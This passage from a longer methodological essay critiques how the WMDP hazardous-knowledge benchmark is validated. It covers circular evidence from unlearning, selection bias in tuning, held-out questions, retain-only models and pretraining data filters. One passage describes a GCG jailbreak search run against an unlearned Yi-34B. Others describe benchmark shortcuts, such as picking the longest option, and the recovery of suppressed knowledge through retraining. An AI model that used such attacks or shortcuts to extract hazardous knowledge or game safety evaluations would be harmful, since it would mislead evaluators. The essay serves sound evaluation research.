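EvoMU searches for better unlearning formulas. A small language model proposes loss functions, the quantities that training tries to make as small as possible. The program trains a model with each one, scores the result, and has the language model write variations on the best. For WMDP the search arrived at this loss, averaged over pairs of examples:

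L = 1.5 · (log p_new(forget) − log p_old(forget)) − (log p_new(retain) − log p_old(retain)).

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and the original model assign to the recorded answer. Making L smaller lowers the probability of the correct answers to the forget questions and raises it for the retain questions, with more weight on the forgetting. The training therefore directly teaches the model not to give the correct answers to WMDP's biology questions.

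It works well by that measure. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 73% to 25%, the level of guessing, while its MMLU score fell from 65% to 53%. The best competing method also reached 25% but lowered the MMLU score to 44%.

This is almost fully circular. If the forget set consisted of 1,273 questions about the rules of cricket, the same training would presumably lower accuracy on those too. The earlier example with Bayes' rule assumed a 0.8 probability that the score on an invalid test would fall after unlearning. With this kind of training the probability would be close to 1, because the method lowers the score on whatever questions it is given. If it is exactly 1, even an evaluator who knew independently that the method removes hazardous knowledge would learn almost nothing from the fall about whether the test is valid. Her probability that it is valid would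 drop from 0.5 to 0.2375 / (0.2375 + 0.25) = 0.487.

Batorski and Swoboda use WMDP to compare methods and, like others who do so, don't offer the fall in score as evidence for the benchmark. Treating their finished model as a known member of the low group would be an error.

### What splitting the questions cures

The standard remedy in machine learning is to keep some questions back. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, a paper from November 2026, divided each of WMDP's three subjects at random into four parts that share no questions:

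- 20% to locate the components of the model that matter for its answers
- 30% to find the directions in its activations that distinguish hazardous questions from similar harmless ones
- 30% to train the removal
- 20% to test the result.

They also chose their settings without looking at the test set. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the biology questions held back for testing fell from 64.8% to 37.8%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests. The models and methods also differ, so the higher final score doesn't measure how much EvoMU gained by training on its test questions.

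The split rules out the possibility that the fall occurred only because the model learned to avoid the right answers to particular questions. Such a model would do as well as before on questions it had never seen, but this one did much worse on them.

The same specialists wrote the questions in all four parts, using the same format, the same threat models and often the same papers. Suppose that one paper gave rise to five closely related biology questions and that one of them lands in the test part. If a random split puts 20% of questions in the test part, the probability that at least one of the other four lands in the parts used for building the method is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The 122 questions that Li and colleagues withheld came from the same writing process too.

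Assigning whole papers to one part or another would solve this problem and show whether a method trained on some hazardous topics also affects others. It still would not reveal that the writers had chosen the wrong topics, as with the tomato viruses, or that all the questions share a flaw. For example, if models can often guess the right option because it is the longest, a method that stops them from using this clue will lower the score on every part.

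Splitting also makes the test smaller. One fifth of the biology questions is about 255. At an accuracy of 37.8%, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to the choice of questions, is then about 3 points. For chemistry, with about 82 test questions, it is more than 5 points. Das and Roy report much narrower error margins, 0.9 points for the biology result. These margins cover differences among repeated runs, and Das and Roy state that the margins exclude the uncertainty from individual questions. In biology, their method beat ordinary gradient ascent by 1.1 points, or about three questions.

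### Choosing the run with the lowest score

People who never train on the benchmark's questions can still make the group definition depend on the benchmark if they use its scores to choose settings. For an unlearning method, these settings include which layer to change, how long to train and how much weight to give the retain set. Li and colleagues tried a range of values for each setting and plotted the results by WMDP and MMLU accuracy. For one of the older methods, they tried all 36 combinations of four learning rates, three training lengths and three forget weights. EvoMU tests 65 loss functions in each search and ranks them by a score that weights forgetting and general performance equally.

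If researchers keep the run with the lowest WMDP score, part of its advantage will be luck. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. With 1,273 questions and an accuracy near 30%, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,273) = 0.0128, or about 1.3 points.

Suppose 20 runs are equally good. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the luckiest run would look about 1.87 × 1.28 = 2.4 points better than it is, and a true 30% would appear as 27.6%. With 65 runs, the difference rises only to about 3 points. These figures are on the high side because all the runs answer the same questions and similar models tend to get the same ones wrong, so luck separates them less.

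This hardly matters next to a fall of more than 40 points. It matters more when papers rank methods that differ by a point or two, and when test sets are small. With 255 questions, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good runs would, by chance, look up to 5.4 points better than it is.

The more serious danger is that the search finds a method that exploits the test. There can be real differences in how far runs lower the score without any difference in how much knowledge they remove. Some settings may produce a model that picks the last option whenever a question mentions a virus, much as Gu and colleagues' unlearned models tended to pick the last option whatever it contained. Such a model would consistently score about 25%, even on new WMDP questions, so holding back part of the test would not expose it.

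Requiring a good MMLU score is only a partial safeguard. MMLU also consists of four-choice questions, so the requirement excludes models that can no longer answer such questions at all. It does not exclude a model that fails on them only when the subject looks hazardous. A search for settings that give low WMDP scores and high MMLU scores will favor such models if any of the settings produce them.

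Choosing the setting with the largest fall in score can overstate how much knowledge was removed. In a simple example, the fall is the sum of two parts, the knowledge removed and a breakdown in handling questions on the subject. Across settings, the parts vary independently and normally, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The total fall then has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the largest fall among 20 settings is on average 13.2 points greater than the mean. On average, only half of that difference, 6.6 points, comes from removing more knowledge. The other half comes from a greater breakdown in handling questions and, unlike a difference due to luck, remains when someone repeats the test with new questions.

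One comparison gives some evidence of how much tuning contributed to EvoMU's results. Batorski and Swoboda took the loss that their search had found for TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and used it unchanged on WMDP. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 33%, compared with 25% for the loss found for WMDP, and MMLU stayed at 62% rather than 53%. They see this as an argument against simple overfitting to one benchmark. The argument is fair, since most of the fall occurred with a loss that nobody had selected by WMDP scores. The two losses have almost the same formula, but the forget term has a weight of 1.2 in one and 1.5 in the other, and the length of training differs. For WMDP, the search had mostly found a stronger setting, which lowered biology accuracy by 8 more points and MMLU by 9 more. Both versions trained on the WMDP questions, so the comparison can't show the effect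 of training on them.

### Validity from thrown tags

Psychologists encountered the problem of selection long before machine learning researchers did. Edward Cureton (1950), in *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney*, showed how a tester can get an excellent validity figure from pure chance. He used 85 numbered tags and the grades of 29 students. For each student, he threw the tags on a table and recorded which landed number up, as if these were the student's answers to 85 test items.

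He then selected tags the way test developers often selected real items. He kept the 24 that best separated students with good grades from students with poor ones, whether they had landed number up more often for the first group or the second. He scored every student on these 24 tags, counting each in the direction that fitted the grades. The scores correlated 0.82 with the grades, which would be an extraordinary result for a real test. New throws for the same students would have given a correlation near zero on average.

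The high figure is to be expected. With only 29 students, a tag unrelated to grades has about a 30% chance of showing a correlation with them of at least 0.2, positive or negative. Among 85 tags, a couple of dozen will do so. Each of these correlations is weak, but the selection has lined them up in the same direction, so adding the tags together produces a strong correlation.

Cureton chose items to fit the people, whereas a researcher who tunes an unlearning method chooses models to fit the items. Selection inflates the result more in Cureton's case, because he had few students and many tags to choose from, while WMDP has over a thousand biology questions and tuning usually involves a few dozen runs. A closer parallel would be a benchmark whose makers kept the questions that best separated original models from unlearned ones, then reported how well the benchmark separates those same models.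 Keeping questions because experts did better on them than novices carries the same risk if the makers then report the expert-novice gap for the same people.

The problem persisted even after researchers knew about it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience*, described a version of it in brain imaging that they called double dipping. A scan divides the brain into many thousands of small volumes. Researchers would pick the volumes that responded most strongly to, say, pictures of faces, and then use the same scans to report how strongly those volumes respond to faces. Since this selection favors volumes where random noise raised the measured response, the reported response is too large, and a response can appear where none exists.

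They examined all 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of the studies, and another 14% didn't give enough detail to tell. The studies in the 42% were not necessarily wrong. A strong effect survives some double dipping, although its reported size will be inaccurate, and a paper's conclusion did not always depend on the faulty analysis.

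Their remedy is to select with one set of data and measure with another, as Das and Roy do with their four parts. This solves most of the problem in brain imaging, where selection mainly exploits noise, which differs from one scan to the next. In a hazard benchmark, a search can also exploit the format and the choice of topics, which are the same in every part.

### How much a shared part can produce

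In one situation, the effect of a partial circle can be calculated exactly. Evaluators sometimes combine several kinds of evidence into one rating of how hazardous a model is and then divide the models into groups by that rating. Suppose that one of the ingredients is the benchmark they want to check. The rating is

C = w · T + (1 − w) · E,

where T is the benchmark score, E is all the other evidence, and w is the weight of the benchmark, between 0 and 1. To find out what the circle alone can do, assume the worst about the benchmark, which is that T and E are completely independent. Its scores then have nothing to do with any other sign of hazardous knowledge. Assume also that T and E have the same variance, σ².

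The covariance of T and C is wσ², because only the first term of C has anything in common with T. The variance of C is (w² + (1 − w)²)σ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the benchmark and the rating:

r = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

If the scores are also normally distributed and the evaluator splits the models at the median rating, the AUC is 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(r/√2).

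| Weight of the benchmark, w | Correlation with the rating, r | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A worthless benchmark that makes up half of the rating reaches an AUC of 0.83, which many readers would accept as good evidence of validity. At a weight of 0.2 the effect is modest, though researchers in many fields would still consider a correlation of 0.24 a real relationship. In the bottom row, the rating is based entirely on the benchmark, so the AUC is 1, the same value that a cutoff guarantees.

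The stated weight can understate the benchmark's influence. If the standard deviation of its scores is twice that of the other evidence, a weight of 0.2 produces a correlation of 0.45 instead of 0.24. This can easily happen when an evaluator averages models' test scores, which might range from 25% to 80%, with expert ratings that are all close together.

For a combined rating, the evaluator can remove the circularity by leaving the benchmark out and forming the groups from E alone. Psychologists similarly check a single test item by comparing it with the total of the other items. With the worthless benchmark above, the expected AUC would drop to 0.5.

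This subtraction is not possible for a forget set or a tuned method. The 92.9% of biology answers with a matching keyword and the number of runs in a search both show that the benchmark was used to make the low group, but neither gives a value of w, so the size of the benchmark's share is unknown. To remove that share, an evaluator has to form the groups again with models whose makers did not use the benchmark's papers, questions or scores.

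## The WMDP authors' check on 122 withheld questions

An evaluator can also keep the same models and change the questions. Li and colleagues did this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models that did well on WMDP also did well on these questions, and after unlearning they did badly on both. Li and colleagues cite this experiment, in section 5.4 of their paper, as empirical evidence for the much larger claim that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use".

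### The result and the claims made from it

Li and colleagues asked specialists to flag any question that contained sensitive information, and had two more specialists check every biology and chemistry question. They removed 122 biology questions as a result. In the March 2024 preprint, they tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on these questions before and after unlearning with CUT, using the public test's four-choice format.

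After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and Yi-34B's fell from 76.3% to 30.9%. Li and colleagues show the private scores only in a chart and describe them in the text as similar to the public scores. Presumably both models answered well over half of the private questions correctly before unlearning and about 30% afterward.

The later version of the paper, with RMU and the shorter question set, is less clear about how many models were tested on the private questions. It names only Zephyr-7B but reports that "both models" did similarly on the two sets. The phrase may be left over from the preprint, or it may mean Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning.

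Descriptions of the result also vary in strength. In section 5.4, Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. In a summary for the Center for AI Safety, they write that unlearning removed the models' knowledge on the private questions. AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* describes the effect as reduced "capabilities" on both sets. In the more cautious abstract of the ICML version, Li and colleagues mention neither the private questions nor the claim that low scorers are less capable, and write only that unlearning "may be a concrete path towards reducing malicious use". All these statements rest on the same fall in accuracy on four-choice questions.

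### A second set of questions from the same writers

The private questions were independent of the public test in that none of them appeared in it. As with the questions Das and Roy held back, a lower score on them can't be due to the model learning to avoid particular right answers or to a lucky choice of settings. It also helps that specialists judged the questions' sensitivity by their content, not by how models answered them.

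The private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, covered the same field and had the same four-choice format. The check also used the same models and unlearning method, and the forget set may have included papers on which the private questions were based.

The two sets have so much in common that their results would probably agree even if both measured the wrong thing. Li and colleagues therefore need separate evidence that accuracy on the private questions measures hazardous knowledge before they can use those questions as a criterion for WMDP.

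A high private score provides some of that evidence. If Yi-34B scored close to its public 76% on the private questions, it chose the right answer to most of the questions that specialists considered too sensitive to publish. It may have used clues in the wording for some of them, but it probably could not have done so well without knowing much of the material. The scores before unlearning are therefore decent evidence that a model with the public knowledge often has the sensitive knowledge too.

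A low score is harder to interpret. A model may score 30% because it doesn't know the answers, or because it can no longer process a question about viruses. The claim that low scorers are less capable of malicious use depends on the low-scoring half of the experiment.

### How much four scores can show

With 122 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points at 65% accuracy and 4.1 points at 30%. These figures treat the 122 as a sample of the sensitive questions the specialists might have written. A fall from 65% to 30% is nearly six times the standard error of the difference, so chance can't explain it.

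The exact level after unlearning is much less certain. Suppose an unlearned model scores 30% on the private questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 38%, so the model could be guessing on every question, or it could know a fair number of the answers. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of k + (1 − k)/4. At 38%, k is about 0.17, or about 21 of the 122 questions. The difference between knowing none and knowing 21 matters because the questions were chosen for their dangerous answers.

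Li and colleagues also describe performance on the two sets as correlated. Two models, each tested before and after unlearning, give only four points to correlate, two high and two low. Any two tests on which unlearning lowers scores by a similar amount will therefore produce a high correlation. Suppose each model's private scores had been the other's public scores, so that Zephyr-7B scored 76.3% and then 30.9%, and Yi-34B scored 65.5% and then 29.3%. The private set would then rank the two models in the opposite order from WMDP, both before and after unlearning, but the correlation would still be 0.93.

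The claim that lower-scoring models are less capable applies to models in general, including those that haven't undergone unlearning. The only evidence here about differences between such models is the comparison of the original Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which scored 10.8 points apart on the public questions. The 122 private questions could barely confirm even that gap, because the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on them is nearly 6 points if the models' errors are independent.

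Li and colleagues could have collected more data points. The later version of their paper reports public scores for nine models whose weights they could run: three originals, three after RMU, and three copies of Zephyr-7B after the older unlearning methods, which lowered its score only partway. Testing those three copies on the private questions would have shown whether private scores also fall partway when public scores do, and whether the two scores still agree for methods other than RMU.

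### Lost hazardous knowledge, lost biology or lost answers

Accuracy could have fallen on both sets for at least three reasons. RMU may have removed hazardous knowledge, disrupted the model's knowledge of biology in general, or damaged its ability to answer this kind of question. The paper's other results help distinguish between these explanations. The table gives accuracy before and after RMU. Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit of removing chemistry knowledge would outweigh the damage to general ability.

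| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8% → 45.8% | 58.6% → 55.4% | 55.2% → 54.7% |

The college biology scores rule out a general loss of biology knowledge. Zephyr-7B answered 98 of MMLU's 144 college biology questions correctly before RMU and 91 afterward. Yi-34B also answered seven fewer correctly after RMU, and Mixtral answered two fewer.

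In virology, however, Zephyr-7B went from 87 correct answers out of 166 to 43, when guessing would give about 41. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes too much of this introductory material.

RMU removed 84% of Zephyr-7B's margin over guessing on WMDP biology and 97% of its margin on introductory virology. For Yi-34B, it removed 89% of the biology margin and all of the virology margin, and for Mixtral, 82% and 63%. The virology figures are rough because the test is short, but for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, nothing suggests that RMU affected hazardous knowledge more than textbook virology.

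The private score may therefore have fallen because the models lost knowledge of virology as a whole. More than half of WMDP's public biology questions, 689 of 1,273, belong to three categories that mostly concern viruses: dual-use virology, viral vectors and enhanced pandemic pathogens. If the private questions have a similar mix, losing knowledge of introductory virology would be enough to lower the private score.

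A defender of the claim could accept all of this and still fairly reply that these particular models are less dangerous, as well as less useful to a medical student, because a model that has lost the whole subject of virology can't give much help with a viral weapon. But this doesn't show that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge rather than general knowledge of virology. A model might know textbook virology well but lack the sensitive parts, and a general virology test would wrongly put it in the high group.

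The table also rules out a broad version of the third explanation, damage to answering. WMDP's chemistry questions have the same format as its biology questions and also deal with weapons, yet Zephyr-7B's score on them did not change. So RMU did not stop the models from answering four-choice questions in general, or dangerous-sounding questions in general.

A narrower version is harder to dismiss. RMU may make a model break down whenever a text is about viruses, regardless of what the model still knows. This would lower the WMDP biology, private and virology scores together and leave the college biology and chemistry scores nearly unchanged, which is the pattern in the table.

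There is some direct evidence of such a breakdown. Li and colleagues tried to get Yi-34B to answer a question about making influenza more virulent, using GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a question. The original model began a coherent answer within 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, the unlearned model produced little except the words "more" and "A", repeated. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning withstands attack, but the output looks more like malfunction than ignorance, because a person who knows nothing about influenza would still answer in sentences. However, they tested only one biology question this way, and the added string was itself gibberish, which may have contributed.

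CUT was meant to make the model resemble a novice. Li and colleagues recorded the model's activations when they told it that it was a novice in a subject and when they told it that it was an expert, and used the difference as the direction in which to push. AI Safety Newsletter accordingly described CUT as retraining models to behave like novices. Li and colleagues later found that a random direction worked just as well, because CUT worked by making the activations larger, so they simplified it to RMU. The low scores therefore don't depend on making the model resemble a novice. Li and colleagues also found that further training on the cybersecurity forget set brought the WMDP cybersecurity score back, which is easier to explain if some of the knowledge was still there.

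None of this proves that the sensitive knowledge survived. Removal and breakdown can also happen in the same model. The private questions can't distinguish between them, since either should produce a score near 25%.

### A result that would have supported more

The experiment does support the narrower claim that the effect of unlearning extends to questions outside the benchmark, including ones that specialists consider more sensitive. Developers who have only the public questions can therefore expect a large fall in scores on them to come with a large fall on withheld questions of the same kind, at least with CUT or RMU. Li and colleagues could have found instead that scores on the withheld questions stayed at 65% while scores on the public ones fell to 30%, which would have made WMDP a poor guide to the effect of unlearning on sensitive questions.

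To support the claim about hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues would have needed a second unlearned model as a negative control. They could have used RMU to remove hazardous virology from one copy of Zephyr-7B and harmless virology, such as the study of plant viruses, from another, with both runs changing the activations by about the same amount. The claim would have been supported if the first copy had scored near 25% on the withheld questions and still scored about 52% on introductory virology, while the second scored near 65% on the withheld questions and failed questions on plant viruses. A general loss of virology would have lowered the first copy's introductory score, and a breakdown on any text about viruses would have lowered the second copy's score on the withheld questions. The 122 questions would have been enough to detect the difference, because a gap of 40 points is about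 seven standard errors.

Supporting the phrase "less capable for malicious use" would have required showing that the two copies also differed on a task other than four-option multiple choice. Specialists could, for instance, have asked both copies to find the faults in a failed laboratory procedure and graded the written answers without knowing which copy had produced them. If the first copy had done clearly worse on procedures requiring the sensitive knowledge, and no worse on ordinary ones, its low WMDP score would have coincided with a loss of practical ability. If both copies had done equally well, the low score would have been a poor guide to what the model could help someone do.

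## Groups defined by what a model was trained on

A researcher who controls a model's training data can assign the model to a group before running any test. A model that was never trained on certain facts belongs in the low group for those facts, whatever it later scores. Unlearning researchers call this a retain-only model because they train it on the retain set but not the forget set. They normally use it as the standard that an unlearned model should match, but it can also provide an independent check on a benchmark. Li and colleagues had no such model for WMDP, which is partly why they could not tell from their results whether a model had lost knowledge or broken down.

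### Sixty models and twenty invented authors

The most thorough use of this criterion so far involves harmless, made-up facts. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) examined which common measures of forgetting reliably detect knowledge. It used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and took 10% of the questions (400) as the forget set. Because the authors are invented, a model can learn about them only from TOFU's own material.

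They then trained 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, in two pools of 30. Every copy learned about the other 90% of the authors. The pools differed in what else the models read:

- The high pool also read the facts in the forget set, in one of three forms: the original questions and answers, the same questions with reworded answers, or long biographies in the style of Wikipedia.
- The low pool read nothing more, or the forget questions with wrong answers, or biographies of real celebrities.

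Dorna and colleagues trained models on each of the three kinds of data at five learning rates and saved each model after 5 and 10 passes through the data, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 models per pool.

The varied formats make it harder for a metric to pass the check for the wrong reason. Some models were trained on the facts only through biographies, without TOFU's question-and-answer pairs, while others were trained on the same question format but with wrong answers. A metric that detects familiarity with the format, like the hypothetical virology test that rewarded single-letter replies, would rank many of these models incorrectly.

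Dorna and colleagues ran 12 metrics on all 60 models and calculated how well each separated the pools. They also reworded the test questions so that a model could not do well just by memorizing their wording. The table shows four of the results.

| Metric | What it measures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | The probability of a reworded correct answer, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of a similar wrong answer | 0.95 |
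| Extraction Strength | How little of the correct answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly | 0.92 |
| ROUGE | How much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with the correct answer | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased Probability | The probability the model gives to a reworded correct answer | 0.71 |

The other eight metrics scored between 0.81 and 0.93. Each would have been guaranteed a score of 1 if the groups had been defined by a cutoff on that metric's own scores.

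With so few models, these figures are approximate. For two groups of n models each, a standard formula for the standard error of an AUC of A is

√{[A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / n²}.

The formula gives a standard error of about 0.06 for ROUGE (A = 0.79, n = 30), 0.03 for Truth Ratio and 0.07 for Paraphrased Probability. Truth Ratio is clearly better than Paraphrased Probability at separating these pools, but the difference between 0.95 and 0.92 could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the 30 models in a pool as independent when they are 15 training runs saved at two points each. With 15 models per pool, ROUGE's standard error would be about 0.08.

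### Why some metrics put models in the wrong order

An AUC of 0.79 means ROUGE gave the higher score to the model with the knowledge in about 711 of the 900 possible pairs. Dorna and colleagues point out that a model can get a high ROUGE score by matching parts of the answer that are unrelated to the fact being tested. If the correct answer is "Her father worked as a baker in Lisbon" and the model answers "Her father worked as a plumber in Lisbon", seven of the eight words match even though the job is wrong. The low-pool models that learned wrong answers would tend to make this kind of mistake.

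Paraphrased Probability has the lowest AUC of the 12 and Truth Ratio has the highest, although both start from the probability of a reworded correct answer. The gap arises because Truth Ratio compares that probability with the probability of a wrong answer. Suppose a model trained on a fact gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.002, while a model not trained on it gives them 0.05 and 0.06. Paraphrased Probability ranks the second model higher, 0.05 to 0.02, but Truth Ratio ranks the first higher, 0.91 to 0.45, because the comparison removes each model's general tendency to give such sentences a high or low probability.

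This result mildly supports multiple-choice benchmarks such as WMDP, which also compare a correct answer with wrong ones. But Truth Ratio may have had an advantage in this experiment, because a third of the models in the low pool had been trained on wrong answers to the test questions, which would directly lower their Truth Ratios.

The groups and the test also overlap in subject matter, since the models in the high pool learned the facts that the test covers. Unlike with WMDP's source papers, the overlap is harmless here because Dorna and colleagues only want to know whether a metric detects knowledge of these 400 answers, which aren't used as a proxy for anything else.

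### Letting each metric choose its models

In a later stage of the same project, the metrics do help select the models. Dorna and colleagues collected about 400 models made with eight unlearning methods and discarded those that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness. For each metric, they then kept only the models that scored as unlearned on it, using the cutoff that had best separated the original 60 models. They retrained these models briefly on the forget set, or stored their weights at lower precision, and checked whether the metric's scores stayed low.

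Their reason is that this is when someone relies on a metric. An engineer whose model still scores high knows the unlearning has failed and doesn't need to stress-test it, but one whose model scores low has to decide whether to believe the score. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know how often a negative test result is wrong would study patients who tested negative.

The selection is reasonable for that question and does not affect the AUCs, which come only from the 60 models with known training. But it makes the later results hard to compare across metrics, because each metric was tested on a different set of models. The relearning measure is the retain-only model's score gain divided by the unlearned model's gain after the same training, capped at 1. If the retain-only model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, the result is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model was partly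 recovering knowledge it already had. Paraphrased Probability, the worst metric at separating the pools, scored 0.98 on this measure, and Truth Ratio, the best, scored 0.43. Some of that difference may come from which models were selected for each metric.

An evaluator could still misuse the selected models by comparing those that Truth Ratio classed as unlearned with those above its cutoff. This would again guarantee an AUC of 1.

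### Scoring lower than a model that never knew

Retain-only models also show what score to expect from a model that lacks the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues combined four metrics into a forgetting score between 0 and 1, where higher means that the model shows less of the knowledge. A retain-only model scored 0.31 rather than 1 because a model that wasn't trained on an author can still match part of an answer or favor a plausible one.

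GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, got 0.97. It can't have left a model knowing less about the authors than one that never read about them. Dorna and colleagues call this over-unlearning, and their rankings of methods show how a definition of success can reward it. GradDiff came first when they ranked methods by forgetting and general usefulness alone, but last when they added measures of how closely a model resembles the retain-only model.

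In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (October 2026) extended the work to models that process images as well as text and found something similar. Their composite forgetting score was 0.687 for a model that had learned the target facts and 0.696 for a retain-only model, a gap of only 0.009 even though the retain-only model was never trained on those facts. The ten unlearning methods scored between 0.684 and 0.781, and eight of them beat the retain-only model by more than that gap. A method's rank on this score is therefore weak evidence of whether it removed the facts.

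Chen and colleagues also repeated the check on 13 individual metrics, using copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with and without the target facts. Truth Ratio had an AUC of 0.814, down from 0.95 in the text-only study, while ROUGE-L reached 0.870. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions had an AUC of only 0.626, and classification accuracy 0.604. A good result for a metric on one kind of model and test is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

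The KS-Test had the highest AUC, 0.991. It compares the distribution of a model's Truth Ratios with that of a retain-only model, so it measures how closely the model resembles one that never learned the facts. The low pool consists of such models, and using one as the reference gives the KS-Test an advantage in recognizing the others. JS Distance, which came second at 0.934, also uses a retain-only reference. Both metrics may still be useful where a retain-only model exists, but their AUCs don't show how well someone could detect knowledge without one.

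Like Dorna and colleagues, they then tested whether each metric was reliable, using only the models whose scores on that metric indicated enough forgetting.

### Models that read less biology

Applying this criterion to real hazards takes much more time and computation. Dorna and colleagues could add invented authors to a finished model, and each experiment on a model of that size takes about 15 minutes. Hazardous biology is already scattered through the web pages that models learn from, so a researcher has to filter those pages and train a new model from scratch.

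For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words), first on web pages and then on a smaller mixture with more scientific text and practice questions. One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, either a strong or a weak filter first removed documents on biology relevant to weapons. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The weak filter did the same for the web pages, but in the smaller mixture it passed such documents to a second program, which kept some of them. All the models were trained on the same amount of text.

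O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions but did not trust the standard score. Always picking the longest option gives 46% correct, and three larger models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time when shown only the four options, without the question. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, although independent guessing would produce only about 20 such questions. O'Brien and colleagues classed these 405 as open to shortcuts and called the other 868 the robust subset.

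They also made a fill-in test from 1,076 questions that make sense without the answer options. The model gets only the question, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. The most likely answer counts as the model's choice, so random guessing still scores 25%.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Fill-in test |
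|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Other tables in the paper give slightly different robust scores for the same models, by at most 0.7 points.

The filtered models scored lower on every version of the test. Their general ability hardly changed, as the unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU and the filtered ones scored 43.2% and 44.8%. The lower test scores are better evidence for WMDP than any drop after unlearning, because the filtered models have no damaged activations that could make them fail questions merely for containing the word "virus".

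O'Brien and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that the filter had removed so many biology quizzes that the models had less practice with the format. They gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the blocklist caught. Both improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points.

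### What 40% means

The scores cast doubt on step 2 of the circular argument, which assumes that a model near 25% lacks hazardous knowledge and a model far above 25% has it. On the full set of questions, the filtered models scored about 40%. Their margin over guessing was more than half the unfiltered model's, although they had been trained on very little of the relevant material. An evaluator using only the score would probably conclude that they had some hazardous knowledge.

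The fill-in test suggests that this would be a mistake. With 1,076 questions, the standard error at chance level is 1.3 points, so 24.4% and 26.8% are both compatible with guessing. Perhaps the filtered models know almost none of the answers and get their extra points on the standard test by comparing the options. But the fill-in test is also harder, and even the unfiltered model scores only 36.3% on it. Weak knowledge may therefore be enough to choose between visible options but not enough to raise the score when the options are hidden.

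Removing all 405 shortcut questions makes the test harder to pass by tricks, but it also makes the test less sensitive, because some of those questions probably measure knowledge. Filtering biology out of training lowered accuracy on them by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one, compared with about 9 on the robust questions. The filtering should have made little difference if the model answered the shortcut questions only by tricks such as picking the longest option. A model that knows biology can sometimes spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, the options describe what an influenza enzyme does, and only one description is accurate.

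A low score was also a poor guide to training history. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics, to the unfiltered model. It then scored lower on the robust questions than the filtered models, although its training data included all the material removed from theirs. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect but did not change the filtered models' scores. An evaluator who ranked these models by score would have concluded that the model with the most exposure had the least knowledge. To find out what knowledge remained, the evaluator would need to try to recover it, by retraining the model or by a method such as activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another.

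The weak point of this experiment is its small number of models. O'Brien and colleagues report scores for four models, each trained with a different combination of strong and weak filtering. All four scored below the unfiltered model on both the robust questions and the fill-in test, so the AUC is 4/4 = 1. If filtering had no effect on scores, the unfiltered model would still score highest one time in five. The four filtered models are also not fully independent, because they share two long training runs, each finished in two ways. The large number of questions makes a lucky choice of questions an unlikely explanation for the gap between these models, but it doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

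### A filter made from WMDP's papers

The filtering set the groups before anyone looked at the models' scores, but it depended on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues took their examples of what to remove from WMDP's biology forget set, which contains 24,453 papers, including those the benchmark's questions were based on. They had a language model search 15,231 of these papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second check for relevance and the removal of terms that were too common in general biology papers, the blocklist contained 6,178 terms. They trained the second program largely on the same papers, with general biology papers as examples of what to keep. To help it recognize the material outside scientific journals, they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles.

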